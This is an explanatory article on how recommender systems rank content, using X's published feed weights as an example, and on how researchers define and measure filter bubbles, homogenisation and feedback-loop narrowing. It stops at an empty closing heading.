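# Filter bubbles, engagement optimisation and user retention in AI recommender systems

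## How a recommender system decides what to show

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user, such as social media posts, videos, songs or products in an online shop. It makes a new selection at nearly every visit. People often complain that such software limits them to narrow feeds and keeps them scrolling longer than they would like. Both complaints depend on details of how the software works.

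Services use recommenders because they have far too much content for users to browse. Twitter's engineers, quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), put the supply at roughly 500 million tweets a day, of which each user would see a handful. No service can run its best model on that many items while a user waits for the screen to load, so engineers split the work into stages. Each stage leaves fewer candidates than the one before and uses a more sophisticated model to choose among them, according to *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025). *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists the usual stages as candidate generation, which may start from billions of items, then ranking, then re-ranking. YouTube and the Chinese video service Kuaishou both use stages like these, according to *GReF* (2025).

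The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2026.

### Finding candidates

When a user opens the feed, the system first loads data about that person, chiefly their recent actions and the accounts they follow. It then gathers posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes to its code: a store of recent posts from followed accounts and a search across everybody else's posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords. The gathering step produces a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released in August 2026. Other services may pass on only hundreds.

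*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this stage favours recall over precision, so it should catch the relevant items even if it also lets through some irrelevant ones. Later stages can remove irrelevant items, but they cannot restore items that never reached them.

The search across other people's posts relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for football. A user who mostly watches cooking videos might have the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a video about baking bread (0.8, 0.1), and a reel of match highlights (0.1, 0.9). To compare user and item, the system takes the dot product, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results:

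- bread video: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- match highlights: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

The bread video ranks first. Real embeddings are much longer (a miniature model that X released for outsiders to run uses 256 numbers), and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning such as "cooking". Training determines what they capture, and a single number may not match anything a person could name. The dot product is high when two lists point in the same direction, but it can also be high because the numbers are large, so an item whose numbers are all large will score well with many users.

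Once it has the scores, a system can keep every item above some threshold, or it can keep the few hundred or thousand items with the highest scores, as X does.

### Where the embeddings come from

The classic way to obtain embeddings is collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on patterns in who chose what, without looking at the content. *Semantics Meet Signals* (Hui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which the predicted relevance of an item to a user is the dot product of their two embeddings, and the system learns both from recorded interactions. Training can start from random numbers. The procedure takes an item that the user chose and one that the user did not, adjusts the numbers a little so that the chosen item scores higher, and repeats this over millions of records. Two people who chose many of the same things end up with similar embeddings, so an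 item that only one of them has found will score well for the other. A music service can recommend a song this way with no record of its genre, language or tempo.

The method needs records of behaviour, but in most catalogues a few items attract a large share of the choices, while a great many attract hardly any. Researchers call these head and tail items. Hui and colleagues describe collaborative filtering as effective for head items but systematically worse for tail items and new items, where there is too little behaviour to learn from. Engineers can fill the gap with a model that processes an item's text or images to compute an embedding. Some newer systems then turn that embedding into a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that similar items share. A content-based embedding is available as soon as someone uploads the item, but it lacks the fine detail about who likes what, which only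 behaviour supplies.

Most of the records are implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, purchases and watch time from which the system infers unstated preferences. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a survey answer, is scarcer because giving it takes effort. A like falls somewhere between the two, and authors differ on how to classify it. Implicit feedback is abundant and takes no extra effort from the user, but it is ambiguous. Someone may watch a video to the end because it was good, because it was appalling, or because they left it playing unattended. An ignored item is even harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked it or never noticed it.

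### Predicting actions and weighting them

Once the pool is small enough, the system can examine each candidate closely. X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, and X adapted it from its language model Grok-1. It takes a user's past actions and a candidate post, and outputs the probability that the user will respond to the post in each of several ways. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post (which engineers call "dwelling") and following the author, as well as unfavourable ones such as blocking the author or reporting the post. By August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model was making about sixty predictions.

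A feed needs a single order, so the system has to boil those predictions down to one number. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The table gives some of the weights in X's code in August 2026. The positive weights come from Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The weight for reports comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and the weight for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code.

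| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

An example with invented probabilities shows how the weights affect ranking. For post A, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, which gives a score of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. Post B is more contentious, with a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.02% of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.047, or about 0.123, and ranks above A. If the weight of a like rises from 0.5 to 2, A scores about 0.227 and B about 0.183, so A ranks above B even though the model's predictions about the user are the same.

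Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points this out to correct a claim, which spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and without a large weight it would never affect the order of posts.

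The weights differ partly because some actions are rarer than others, and partly because people at the company decide what it wants more of. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the weights in X's released code are constants in a configuration file. Data can show how often people reply, but how many likes a reply should be worth depends on the purpose of the feed.

Staff also revise the weights. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the company's 2023 release, noted that platforms do this frequently, and X's later changes support this. By Mick's reading, the weight on "not interested" moved in four steps from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, and the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The actions that count towards the score also change. The 2023 formula apparently did not count time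 spent on a post, while the August 2026 code adds 0.004 for each second the model expects the user to spend on it, so 125 expected seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this. An earlier version of the code that X published seems to have lacked the weights, which left it unclear why some posts rose so high (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*). X said it wanted the August release to let people judge for themselves whether the system is fair (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

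### Reordering the list

X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates. This makes the scores stable and lets the system reuse them, but it also means that eight posts by one author, or eight versions of one joke, could fill the top of the feed if each scored highly. Re-ranking addresses this by considering the list as a whole.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August code lets an author's highest-scoring post keep its full score, while the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. The system can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to test how people react to it. It also weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so near-duplicates lower one another's ranking. The system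 then selects 50 posts and shows 35. The extra posts replace any that a final check removes for spam, violence and similar content.

Other services build this stage differently. *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) describes a common design in which one component proposes several complete lists and another estimates the value of each list as a whole. The aims also vary. *E2E-GRec* names diversity, fairness and monetisation, which can conflict when there are only a few slots to fill.

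### Logging, retraining and testing

As the user scrolls, the service logs what it showed and what the user did. It adds the latest actions to the user's history, which can change the next recommendations within minutes. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the models on the accumulated logs, which changes the embeddings and predicted probabilities for everyone. Recommendations therefore influence the behaviour used to train the models that make later recommendations, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

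Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change is an improvement. They randomly assign users to two groups and change the system for only one of them, for example by raising the reply weight from 5 to 8. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. The company can compare likes per user, minutes spent, or retention, meaning whether users return over later days, weeks or months.

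The test is powerful, but it measures only the outcomes that the company records, and only while it runs. A change that users like at first but tire of over a year will look like a success in a two-week test. The groups are also not fully separate. If the new weights promote a certain kind of post, people may write more posts of that kind, and users in both groups will see them.

### Where the concerns arise

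Critics worry that recommenders narrow what people see, which could most obviously begin during candidate generation. The search fetches items close to the user's embedding, which reflects past reactions, and the user can then react only to what the search fetched. A filter bubble is a narrowing that personalisation causes in this way. Re-ranking for variety and occasionally including an unfamiliar author tend to counteract this, so it is not possible to tell from the design alone whether a given feed narrows over time.

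The worry that services put engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks and watch time) above users' other interests concerns the weighted sum. An interest with no term in the formula affects the order only to the extent that it correlates with one that has a term. For example, no button records a user's wish to learn something or to be in bed by eleven. Nor do any of the fifteen actions in X's May 2026 notes concern retention, meaning whether the user comes back next month. A company that cares about retention has to account for it in another way, for instance by choosing weights that improved it in A/B tests.

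A recommender's logs are biased because users can react only to what the system showed them. The logs therefore contain plenty of data about items that earlier models favoured and very little about the rest. A tail item may have no clicks because nobody wants it or because nobody saw it, and the two cases look the same in a log that records only clicks. Retraining on such a log carries the earlier model's choices into the next one. An A/B test may not reveal the problem, because both groups usually get their feeds from models trained on the same logs.

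## What counts as a filter bubble and how it is measured

Eli Pariser, an internet activist, introduced the idea of the filter bubble in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser warned that personalisation was creating "a unique universe of information for all of us". In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) identify several separate concerns in the book. One was "invisible autopropaganda", in which people keep being shown their own ideas. Pariser also feared that people would have fewer chance encounters that teach them something, and that they would fall further into confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what they already believe). Another concern was that stories about sex, power and gossip would enter the bubble most easily because people read them first.

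These problems can occur separately. Readers learn little from a feed full of celebrity gossip from across the political spectrum, but it is not propaganda. A music service that never surprises its listeners deprives them of chance discoveries without indoctrinating them.

Pariser wrote much more about the dangers of filter bubbles than about how they would form or be detected, so researchers had to supply their own definitions. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects a sample of these definitions, some of which hardly overlap. A 2019 definition describes a group of people who prefer to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders, without mentioning an algorithm, while one from 2022 describes a fall over time in the diversity of one user's recommendations.

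### Echo chambers, selective exposure and cocoons

The 2019 definition is close to what most researchers call an echo chamber, a group whose members mostly hear one another's views. An echo chamber can form without an algorithm, for example on a mailing list. Selective exposure is users' own choice of content that suits their tastes or views. *Should We Worry About Filter Bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-selected personalisation, in which people choose their content, from pre-selected personalisation, in which an algorithm selects it without any deliberate choice by the user.

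A reader who follows only conservative columnists and reads them in order of publication is practising selective exposure. Suppose another reader follows columnists from both sides but clicks a little less often on the liberal ones, and after some weeks the ranking model has moved their columns far down the feed. The algorithm has narrowed the feed, but it learned to do so from the reader's own habits. Most real cases mix the two causes, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing is due to the algorithm.

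Chinese research often uses the term "information cocoon". *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) traces the term to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and treats it as broader than "filter bubble", because it covers narrowing from any mix of causes, including users' own choices.

Wang and colleagues also measure cocoons at the group level. News sites usually have no friend or follower networks to map, so the researchers built a network linking readers to the articles they clicked and used software to find clusters in it. They score a cluster's openness by subtracting the links inside it from the links leading out, then dividing by the total. A cluster with 30 outward links and 70 internal ones scores −0.4. A low score means that the cluster's readers click on much the same articles and few others. These readers may never have communicated with one another, so the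 score is weak evidence of an echo chamber in the ordinary sense.

### What empirical studies look at

Albert and colleagues reviewed what researchers had measured under Pariser's term "filter bubble". They searched four databases for papers published from 2011 through 2024 that used the term together with one for personalisation or recommendation. The search returned 961 records, or 626 without duplicates, and screening reduced these to 116 empirical papers about recommender systems. They excluded papers that assumed a bubble existed and mainly studied its consequences.

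They then coded 40 of the 116, in four rounds of ten. They drew the first ten at random, then chose papers on reducing filter bubbles, papers from outside computer science, and finally papers that modelled the context in which people use a recommender. They noted where each paper looked for the bubble, which parts of the system and the user it modelled, and what it varied. The fourth round produced no new concepts, and when one team member applied the finished scheme to seven newer papers, it needed no changes. This is a sensible way to find the range of meanings in use, but it can't reliably show how common each meaning is, because the team picked most of the papers for what they could add to the scheme.

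Researchers look for filter bubbles in what the algorithm recommends, what users do with those recommendations, or what users come to want. Albert and colleagues give a typical study of each kind.

The 2026 paper's example for exposure is *How should we measure filter bubbles?* (Michiels, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues, 2023), with which it shares two authors. The earlier paper analysed the recommendations that two western European news websites made to real users. The variety of topics fell slightly in the first weeks after a user signed up, but the researchers found no evidence of a fall in political variety.

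For behaviour, the example is a simulation by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. In it, 1,000 artificial users each consume one item per round for 100 rounds. An item's genre is a position on a line, so each user's consumption has an average position and a spread around that average. The definition of the bubble is a ratio:

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity ÷ intra-user diversity

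Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average positions, and intra-user diversity is the variance within each user's consumption, averaged over all users. Recommenders that learned from past consumption produced a weaker bubble than no recommendation, because they drew everyone towards the same popular items. The range of what each user consumed hardly changed.

Whether a filter bubble has weakened can depend on the definition. In a hypothetical case where the variance between users falls from 4 to 1 and the variance within users stays at 2, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.5. By this measure the bubble is a quarter as strong as before, although the average user consumes no wider a range. Anwar and colleagues point out that two earlier studies counted only the narrowness of individual consumption as a filter bubble, and by that definition nothing has changed. Those studies would instead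 have reported a rise in homogenisation (different users consuming increasingly similar items), which is roughly the inverse of this ratio. One recommender that Anwar and colleagues designed widened the average user's consumption but still produced a stronger bubble than no recommendation, because it also moved users further apart.

A 2022 model by Gausen and colleagues is the example of a filter bubble in preferences. Albert and colleagues describe the model as covering users' social surroundings as well as their feeds. Gausen and colleagues compared four algorithms with different objectives and looked for a bubble in how each affected users' preferences. They also measured exposure, so a single paper can study two kinds of filter bubble.

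Adding these results up as evidence for or against the filter bubble would be a mistake, because a feed's content, its reader's clicks and the reader's preferences can change independently. Topics can disappear from a feed without changing what its reader clicks, if the reader never clicked on them anyway. A reader's preferences can also become more fixed while the feed stays as varied as before.

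Stray and colleagues propose to measure what users engage with, what they are shown and what they think, and to test whether each affects the next. They think each of these effects probably exists in some form, though it may be small or depend on context. But researchers have measured the three things in so many different ways that their separate findings do not together establish a feedback loop. Stray and colleagues also argue that a narrow feed matters only if it changes what people think. This argument is convincing for autopropaganda but less so for lost chance encounters, because a person who never comes across a new interest has missed something even if their opinions stay the same.

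### A review that counted the results

For their systematic review, *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) narrowed 312 papers to 34. They wrote that they could "confidently conclude that the filter bubble exists in recommendation systems".

Their own table offers little support for this claim. It lists four papers that tested for a filter bubble and found one, two that tested and found none, and 27 that merely assumed one. Most of the 27 propose a remedy, such as a method for making recommendations more diverse. Anyone proposing a remedy naturally assumes there is a problem, and the inclusion criteria expressly admitted such papers. The exclusion criteria ruled out papers that compared recommendation techniques, and some of those might have contained contrary results. The counts are also inconsistent. The table adds up to 33 papers, and the text mentions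 three studies with empirical evidence where the table has four.

The remaining six tests did not all measure the same thing. One of the two negative results showed that customers who followed an online music service's recommendations came to buy music more similar to each other's, which concerns overlap between users. The other concerned how much people liked unexpected suggestions. Areeb and colleagues also classed a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues as "postulated", although it used real records to compare people who followed film recommendations with people who ignored them.

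In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little empirical evidence to justify worry about filter bubbles. The question was still open in December 2025, when the encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles* (Miotto, Wan and Votta, 2025) described the evidence on their existence and impact as complicated.

### Four measures

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines four common measures of narrowing and applies them to the lists a recommender offers, before the user picks anything. The same formulas work on what users click or buy, so it helps to check which of the three a study measured.

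Category entropy describes how evenly a user's list is spread over categories:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of the list that falls in a category, and the sum runs over all categories in the list. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If ten items are spread evenly over five categories, each category has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is 1.61 nats. If eight of the ten items fall in one category and one each in two others, the entropy is 0.64 nats. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common categories, which is five for the even list and about 1.9 for the uneven one. Researchers usually report the average over all users.

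Entropy depends heavily on the choice of categories. Ten recipe videos have an entropy of 0 if they all count as "cooking" and 2.30 if each belongs to a different cuisine. Yang and colleagues used a catalogue of office products with 5 categories at its coarsest level and 152 at its finest. Ten articles spread evenly over five topics would have a topic entropy of 1.61 even if they were all written from one party's point of view.

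Jaccard overlap compares two users' lists by dividing the number of items that appear on both by the number of different items across the two. Two five-item lists that share two items contain eight different items, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The average over all pairs of users shows how alike their feeds are. Jaccard overlap counts only identical items as shared, so two different videos of the same football match do not count.

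Catalogue coverage is the share of all available items that the system shows to at least one user. As *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) explains, an item counts as covered even if the system recommends it only once, so coverage can be high even when exposure is very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can measure how unequal that exposure is. It is 0 if every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if a single item in a large catalogue gets all of it. Suppose a service with ten items shows one item to each of 100 users. If 91 users see the same item and the other nine each see a different one of the remaining items, coverage is 100% but the Gini coefficient is 0.81.

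These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a service might have 20 videos and two users, Ana and Ben. At first Ana gets five cooking videos and Ben gets five football videos. After an update, each gets five videos, one each on cooking, football, music, news and travel. Their cooking videos differ, but the other four videos are the same.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
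|---|---|---|
| Category entropy, average per user | 0 | 1.61 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0 | 0.67 |
| Catalogue coverage | 50% | 30% |
| Gini coefficient of exposure | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Ana and Ben both have more varied feeds than before, yet they now see nearly the same things, and 14 of the 20 items reach nobody. Whether the update burst a filter bubble therefore depends on which row is used to judge it. A similar but much milder change occurred in a simulation by Yang and colleagues with a catalogue of toys and games. Under one recommender, entropy at the finest category level stayed above its starting value throughout, while the average overlap between users rose from about 0.048 to 0.057. Conversely, if each user narrows into a different niche, entropy falls and overlap stays low.

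### Narrower than what?

Whether any of these numbers is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a reader's personalised news feed has a category entropy of 1.2. It is narrower than an editor's front page with an entropy of 1.6, but wider than the articles the reader finds by searching, if those have an entropy of 0.8. If last year's feed also had an entropy of 1.2, the feed has not narrowed since then.

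Each baseline has drawbacks. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the user's choice of accounts, and the accounts that post most often take up the most space. An editor's front page may cover many subjects, but every reader gets the same one. The overlap between readers is therefore 1, which is the opposite of Pariser's "unique universe" but also complete homogenisation.

Michiels and colleagues compared each user's feed with the same user's earlier feed, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But a recommender has almost no data about a new user, so its first suggestions are likely to be generic, and some loss of variety may simply mean that personalisation has begun. The news also changes, and an election can crowd out other topics for weeks.

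Another approach is to compare recommendations with what people find for themselves. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) used the browsing histories of 50,000 US news readers to compare news reached through social networks and search engines with news reached by going straight to a site. But people may want different things when they use these different routes, so the software may not account for all of the difference. Anwar and colleagues could switch recommendations off completely in their simulation. Their simulated users then chose from all the available items using rough private estimates of each item's quality and genre, which nobody could do with a real catalogue of millions.

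If a filter bubble is a narrowing that personalisation causes, the ideal test would compare a person's feed with the one they would have seen at the same time without personalisation. Nobody can observe both, but an A/B test that turns personalisation off for one group can come close. Even then, some users may want a narrower feed. A chess enthusiast who wants only chess videos may have exactly the same feed, with the same entropy, as someone who would gladly watch something else but is never offered it. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) criticises the usual measures for not separating the bubble from the user's preferences. It proposes a score called "bubble escape potential", designed to measure a bubble's severity independently of the user's behaviour.

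## How repeated retraining can narrow a feed

A feed can narrow over months even if its user's tastes never change. This happens through the feedback loop, each turn of which has four steps:

1. The system shows the user a selection of items.
2. The user clicks on some of them, and cannot click on anything the system left out.
3. The service logs the clicks.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the log, and the new model makes the next selection.

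Suppose a user likes two categories of video, A and B, equally and clicks on one in five videos from each. By accident, the feed starts with 55% A. Out of 100 videos, the user sees 55 from A and 45 from B, and clicks on 11 from A and 9 from B. Suppose each retraining sets a category's share of the feed in proportion to the square of its clicks. The squares are 121 and 81, so A's new share is 121 ÷ 202, or about 60%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a system that sets shares in proportion to clicks.

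| Retrainings so far | A's share, squared clicks | A's share, proportional to clicks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 83% | 55% |
| 4 | 96% | 55% |

Anyone who saw the squared feed after four retrainings would think this user had little interest in B. If the feed had started with 55% B, the same user would have ended up with 96% B.

The squaring represents a ranker that favours its top guesses. Rankers usually fill a few slots with the highest-scoring candidates, so a category that scores slightly better can take much more than its proportional share. The exponent of 2 is arbitrary. A higher exponent would speed up the narrowing, and if the ranker gave every slot to the leading category, that category would reach 100% after one retraining. An exponent below 1 would move the feed back towards an even split.

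The proportional system is safer only on average. With 20 clicks per round, luck alone typically moves A's share by about 11 percentage points, and a category that gets no clicks in a round disappears permanently. If each retraining uses only the latest clicks, every such feed will eventually contain only A or only B. About 55% of them will end up with A, so A's average share across users stays at 55% even though no individual feed still contains both.

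Both systems count clicks without adjusting for how often they showed each category. The user clicked 11 of 55 videos from A and 9 of 45 from B, which is 20% of each.

### When the loop runs away

In the example, the user's tastes stay fixed and only the system's estimate of them changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied a loop in which the tastes change too in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). Their model has one user, whose interest in an item rises with each click on it. The items are independent, so a click on one cooking video doesn't affect interest in another. The loop is degenerate if the user's interests eventually move without limit.

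"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" (2019) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interests in a model of repeated recommendation degenerate, meaning that they move arbitrarily far from where they started, unless the catalogue keeps growing at a steady rate or faster. Exploration, which means showing items that the model does not currently rate highly, slows the process. Because clicks strengthen interest in this model, the recommender mainly affects how fast the user's interests narrow. The proof covers only long-run behaviour, so a service cannot use it to estimate whether the narrowing would take weeks or decades.

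The result also depends on randomness. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) proved that the loop need not occur, even with a fixed catalogue, if certain kinds of random noise affect the user's interests. Jiang and colleagues had found that a little noise could speed the loop up, so the kind of noise and where it enters both matter.

### Users who become more alike

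Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked whether the loop makes users more alike and whether it benefits them. They simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step, and compared six recommenders. Four were ordinary recommenders that ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering. The other two were a random recommender and an "ideal" one that had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item.

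In some simulations, Chaney and colleagues trained the recommender once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, and then observed users for another 50. In others, they gave random recommendations for only ten steps and retrained the recommender at each of the remaining 90. For each user, they found the person whom the recommender represented as most similar and measured the Jaccard overlap between the items the two had consumed. They subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

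After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it kept rising for every recommender except the random one. Utility, the model's measure of how much users benefited from their choices, did not rise to match. Users with lower utility generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender made them most alike and the attribute-based one made them least alike, though still more alike than the ideal.

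These results rest on several assumptions:

- Tastes are fixed, and so is the utility a user gets from each item.
- Users know most of an item's utility before they choose it, 98% on average.
- Each user consumes exactly one item per step and never repeats one.
- New items appear among the recommendations at every step, to represent discoveries made elsewhere.
- Users favour items near the top of the list.

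The last assumption gives the recommender much of its influence. Each user in the model multiplies an item's known appeal by its rank to the power of −0.8 and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore has to be about six times as appealing as the first item to be chosen over it. These users know almost exactly what they like but often choose something they like less because it ranks higher. Chaney and colleagues report that the results held for other ways of discounting lower places.

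The researchers concluded from their simulation that retraining leads users to consume a narrower range of items. This is true of the users as a group, but no individual user's number of different items can fall, because everyone consumes one new item at every step. The overlap measure shows that users became more alike, but not whether any one person's taste, in films for example, became narrower.

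Even the finding about homogenisation depends on how users are paired for comparison. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a general tool for such simulations, reports a replication with 400 trials per recommender that gave broadly similar results, including much stronger homogenisation under repeated retraining. But when Winecoff, Sun and colleagues first paired users by their true tastes rather than by the recommender's representation of them, matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender made users less alike than the ideal recommender did (*Simulation as Experiment*, 2021). The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds. A likely reason for the different results is that users whom a recommender represents as similar receive similar lists from it, so pairing users by those representations selects the ones most likely to overlap.

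### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Chaney and colleagues used invented users and items, whereas *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from real records. The "diversity paradox" is the claim that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse but everyone's combined consumption less diverse.

The main setting in their simulation is the adoption rate, the probability that a user's next choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. They tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When users follow the recommender, they pick from the list at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. Otherwise they choose on their own from a separate pool of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% random items that are new to them. The formula for these choices favours popular items,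 especially for users whose past consumption is concentrated on a few things, but it also gives rare items a bonus and adds random noise.

The simulation starts from six months of real data and then runs for 24 one-month epochs. Each simulated user consumes as many items per day as the real person did. At the end of each month, the simulation retrains the recommender on the accumulated choices and updates the autonomous pool. After the first year, it keeps only the original data and the latest twelve months to save computing time.

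One dataset contains purchases that volunteers in the United States made on Amazon between 2018 and 2020. After filtering, it has 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which appear to be types of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The other covers listening on the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008, with 366 users and 9,254 artists.

Barlacchi and colleagues ran eight recommenders on each dataset, five times per configuration. ItemKNN recommends items that often occur together with ones the user has already chosen. BPR and NeuMF learn embeddings of users and items, and NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL learn from the network of links between users and items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use information such as a user's age or an item's category. No recommender was the most accurate on both datasets.

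To measure individual diversity, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each user's consumption. A higher value means that a few items dominate the user's history. The coefficient measures how evenly consumption is spread across the items in that history, regardless of how many items there are, so someone who bought two products five times each and someone who bought ten products once each both score 0.

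At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had much more even listening under all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some recommenders consumption was slightly less even at middling adoption rates. Comparing users at this one moment suggests that recommendations increase individual diversity. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each adoption rate from month to month, the Gini coefficient rose throughout at every rate, so individual diversity was falling. A table with invented numbers shows how both can be true:

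| Adoption rate | Gini at the start | Gini after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

After 24 months, consumption is more even among users who rely more on recommendations, but it has become less even in both groups by the same amount. Barlacchi and colleagues found roughly this pattern, in which the adoption rate mainly affected how even consumption was at the start and had little effect on the trend.

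The paper's description of the apparent gain in individual diversity as "illusory" seems too strong. A recommender's effect should be measured by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't, at the same time. The comparison across adoption rates does this, and on Last.fm it shows higher individual diversity with the recommender. The separate decline in diversity over time also occurs at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows any recommendations, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. Users' autonomous choices also form a feedback loop, because 40% of the pool they choose from is based on their own earlier choices and another 40% on what is popular.

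Some of the decline may also come from the measure itself. It is defined over a user's whole history, and if the monthly figures are calculated that way too, they can rise even when the user's habits stay the same. For example, a shopper might buy coffee and one new product every month. After one month, each item has one purchase, so the Gini coefficient is 0. After a year, coffee has 12 purchases and twelve other products have one each, so the coefficient is 0.42.

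Consumption can become more even without users discovering new items. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, while artists at almost every level of popularity kept about the same number of listeners as before.

### What happened to the catalogue as a whole

Collective diversity fell more clearly, at least on Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly total purchases were spread across items. Under SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee, the most popular product in their example, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. The average overlap between users more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. Concentration also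 increased over time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

On Last.fm the changes were small. Collective concentration tended to be highest at moderate adoption rates, overlap between users rose by at most about 15%, and ItemKNN sent some new listeners to little-known artists. The Last.fm catalogue is much larger relative to its number of users, so their histories already overlap less. The same software can therefore make shoppers noticeably more alike but have little effect on music listeners.

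In an earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. They used only the Amazon data, with 2,191 users and a partly different set of recommenders. They compared adoption rates at the end of 24 months and found that full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by between 11% under LightGCN, a network-based method, and 35% under NeuMF. The February 2026 paper reversed the conclusion after tracking individual diversity over time, which the earlier version had not done.

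The October version also shows that a recommender can spread a person's purchases more evenly while offering little choice. LightGCN came to recommend only the 20 most popular items. With full adoption, users spread their purchases over those 20, which lowered their individual Gini coefficients, while the overlap between users rose by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the comparison, reduced overlap by up to 33%, so an accurate recommender doesn't have to make users more alike. The gains in individual diversity came mostly from medium and heavy buyers. The lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed, perhaps because the recommenders had too little data about them.

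The paradox still appears in its original form in *Social Physics* (October 2026), which presents it as a remarkable effect of recommenders without distinguishing a comparison between users from a change over time.

### Can a user get out?

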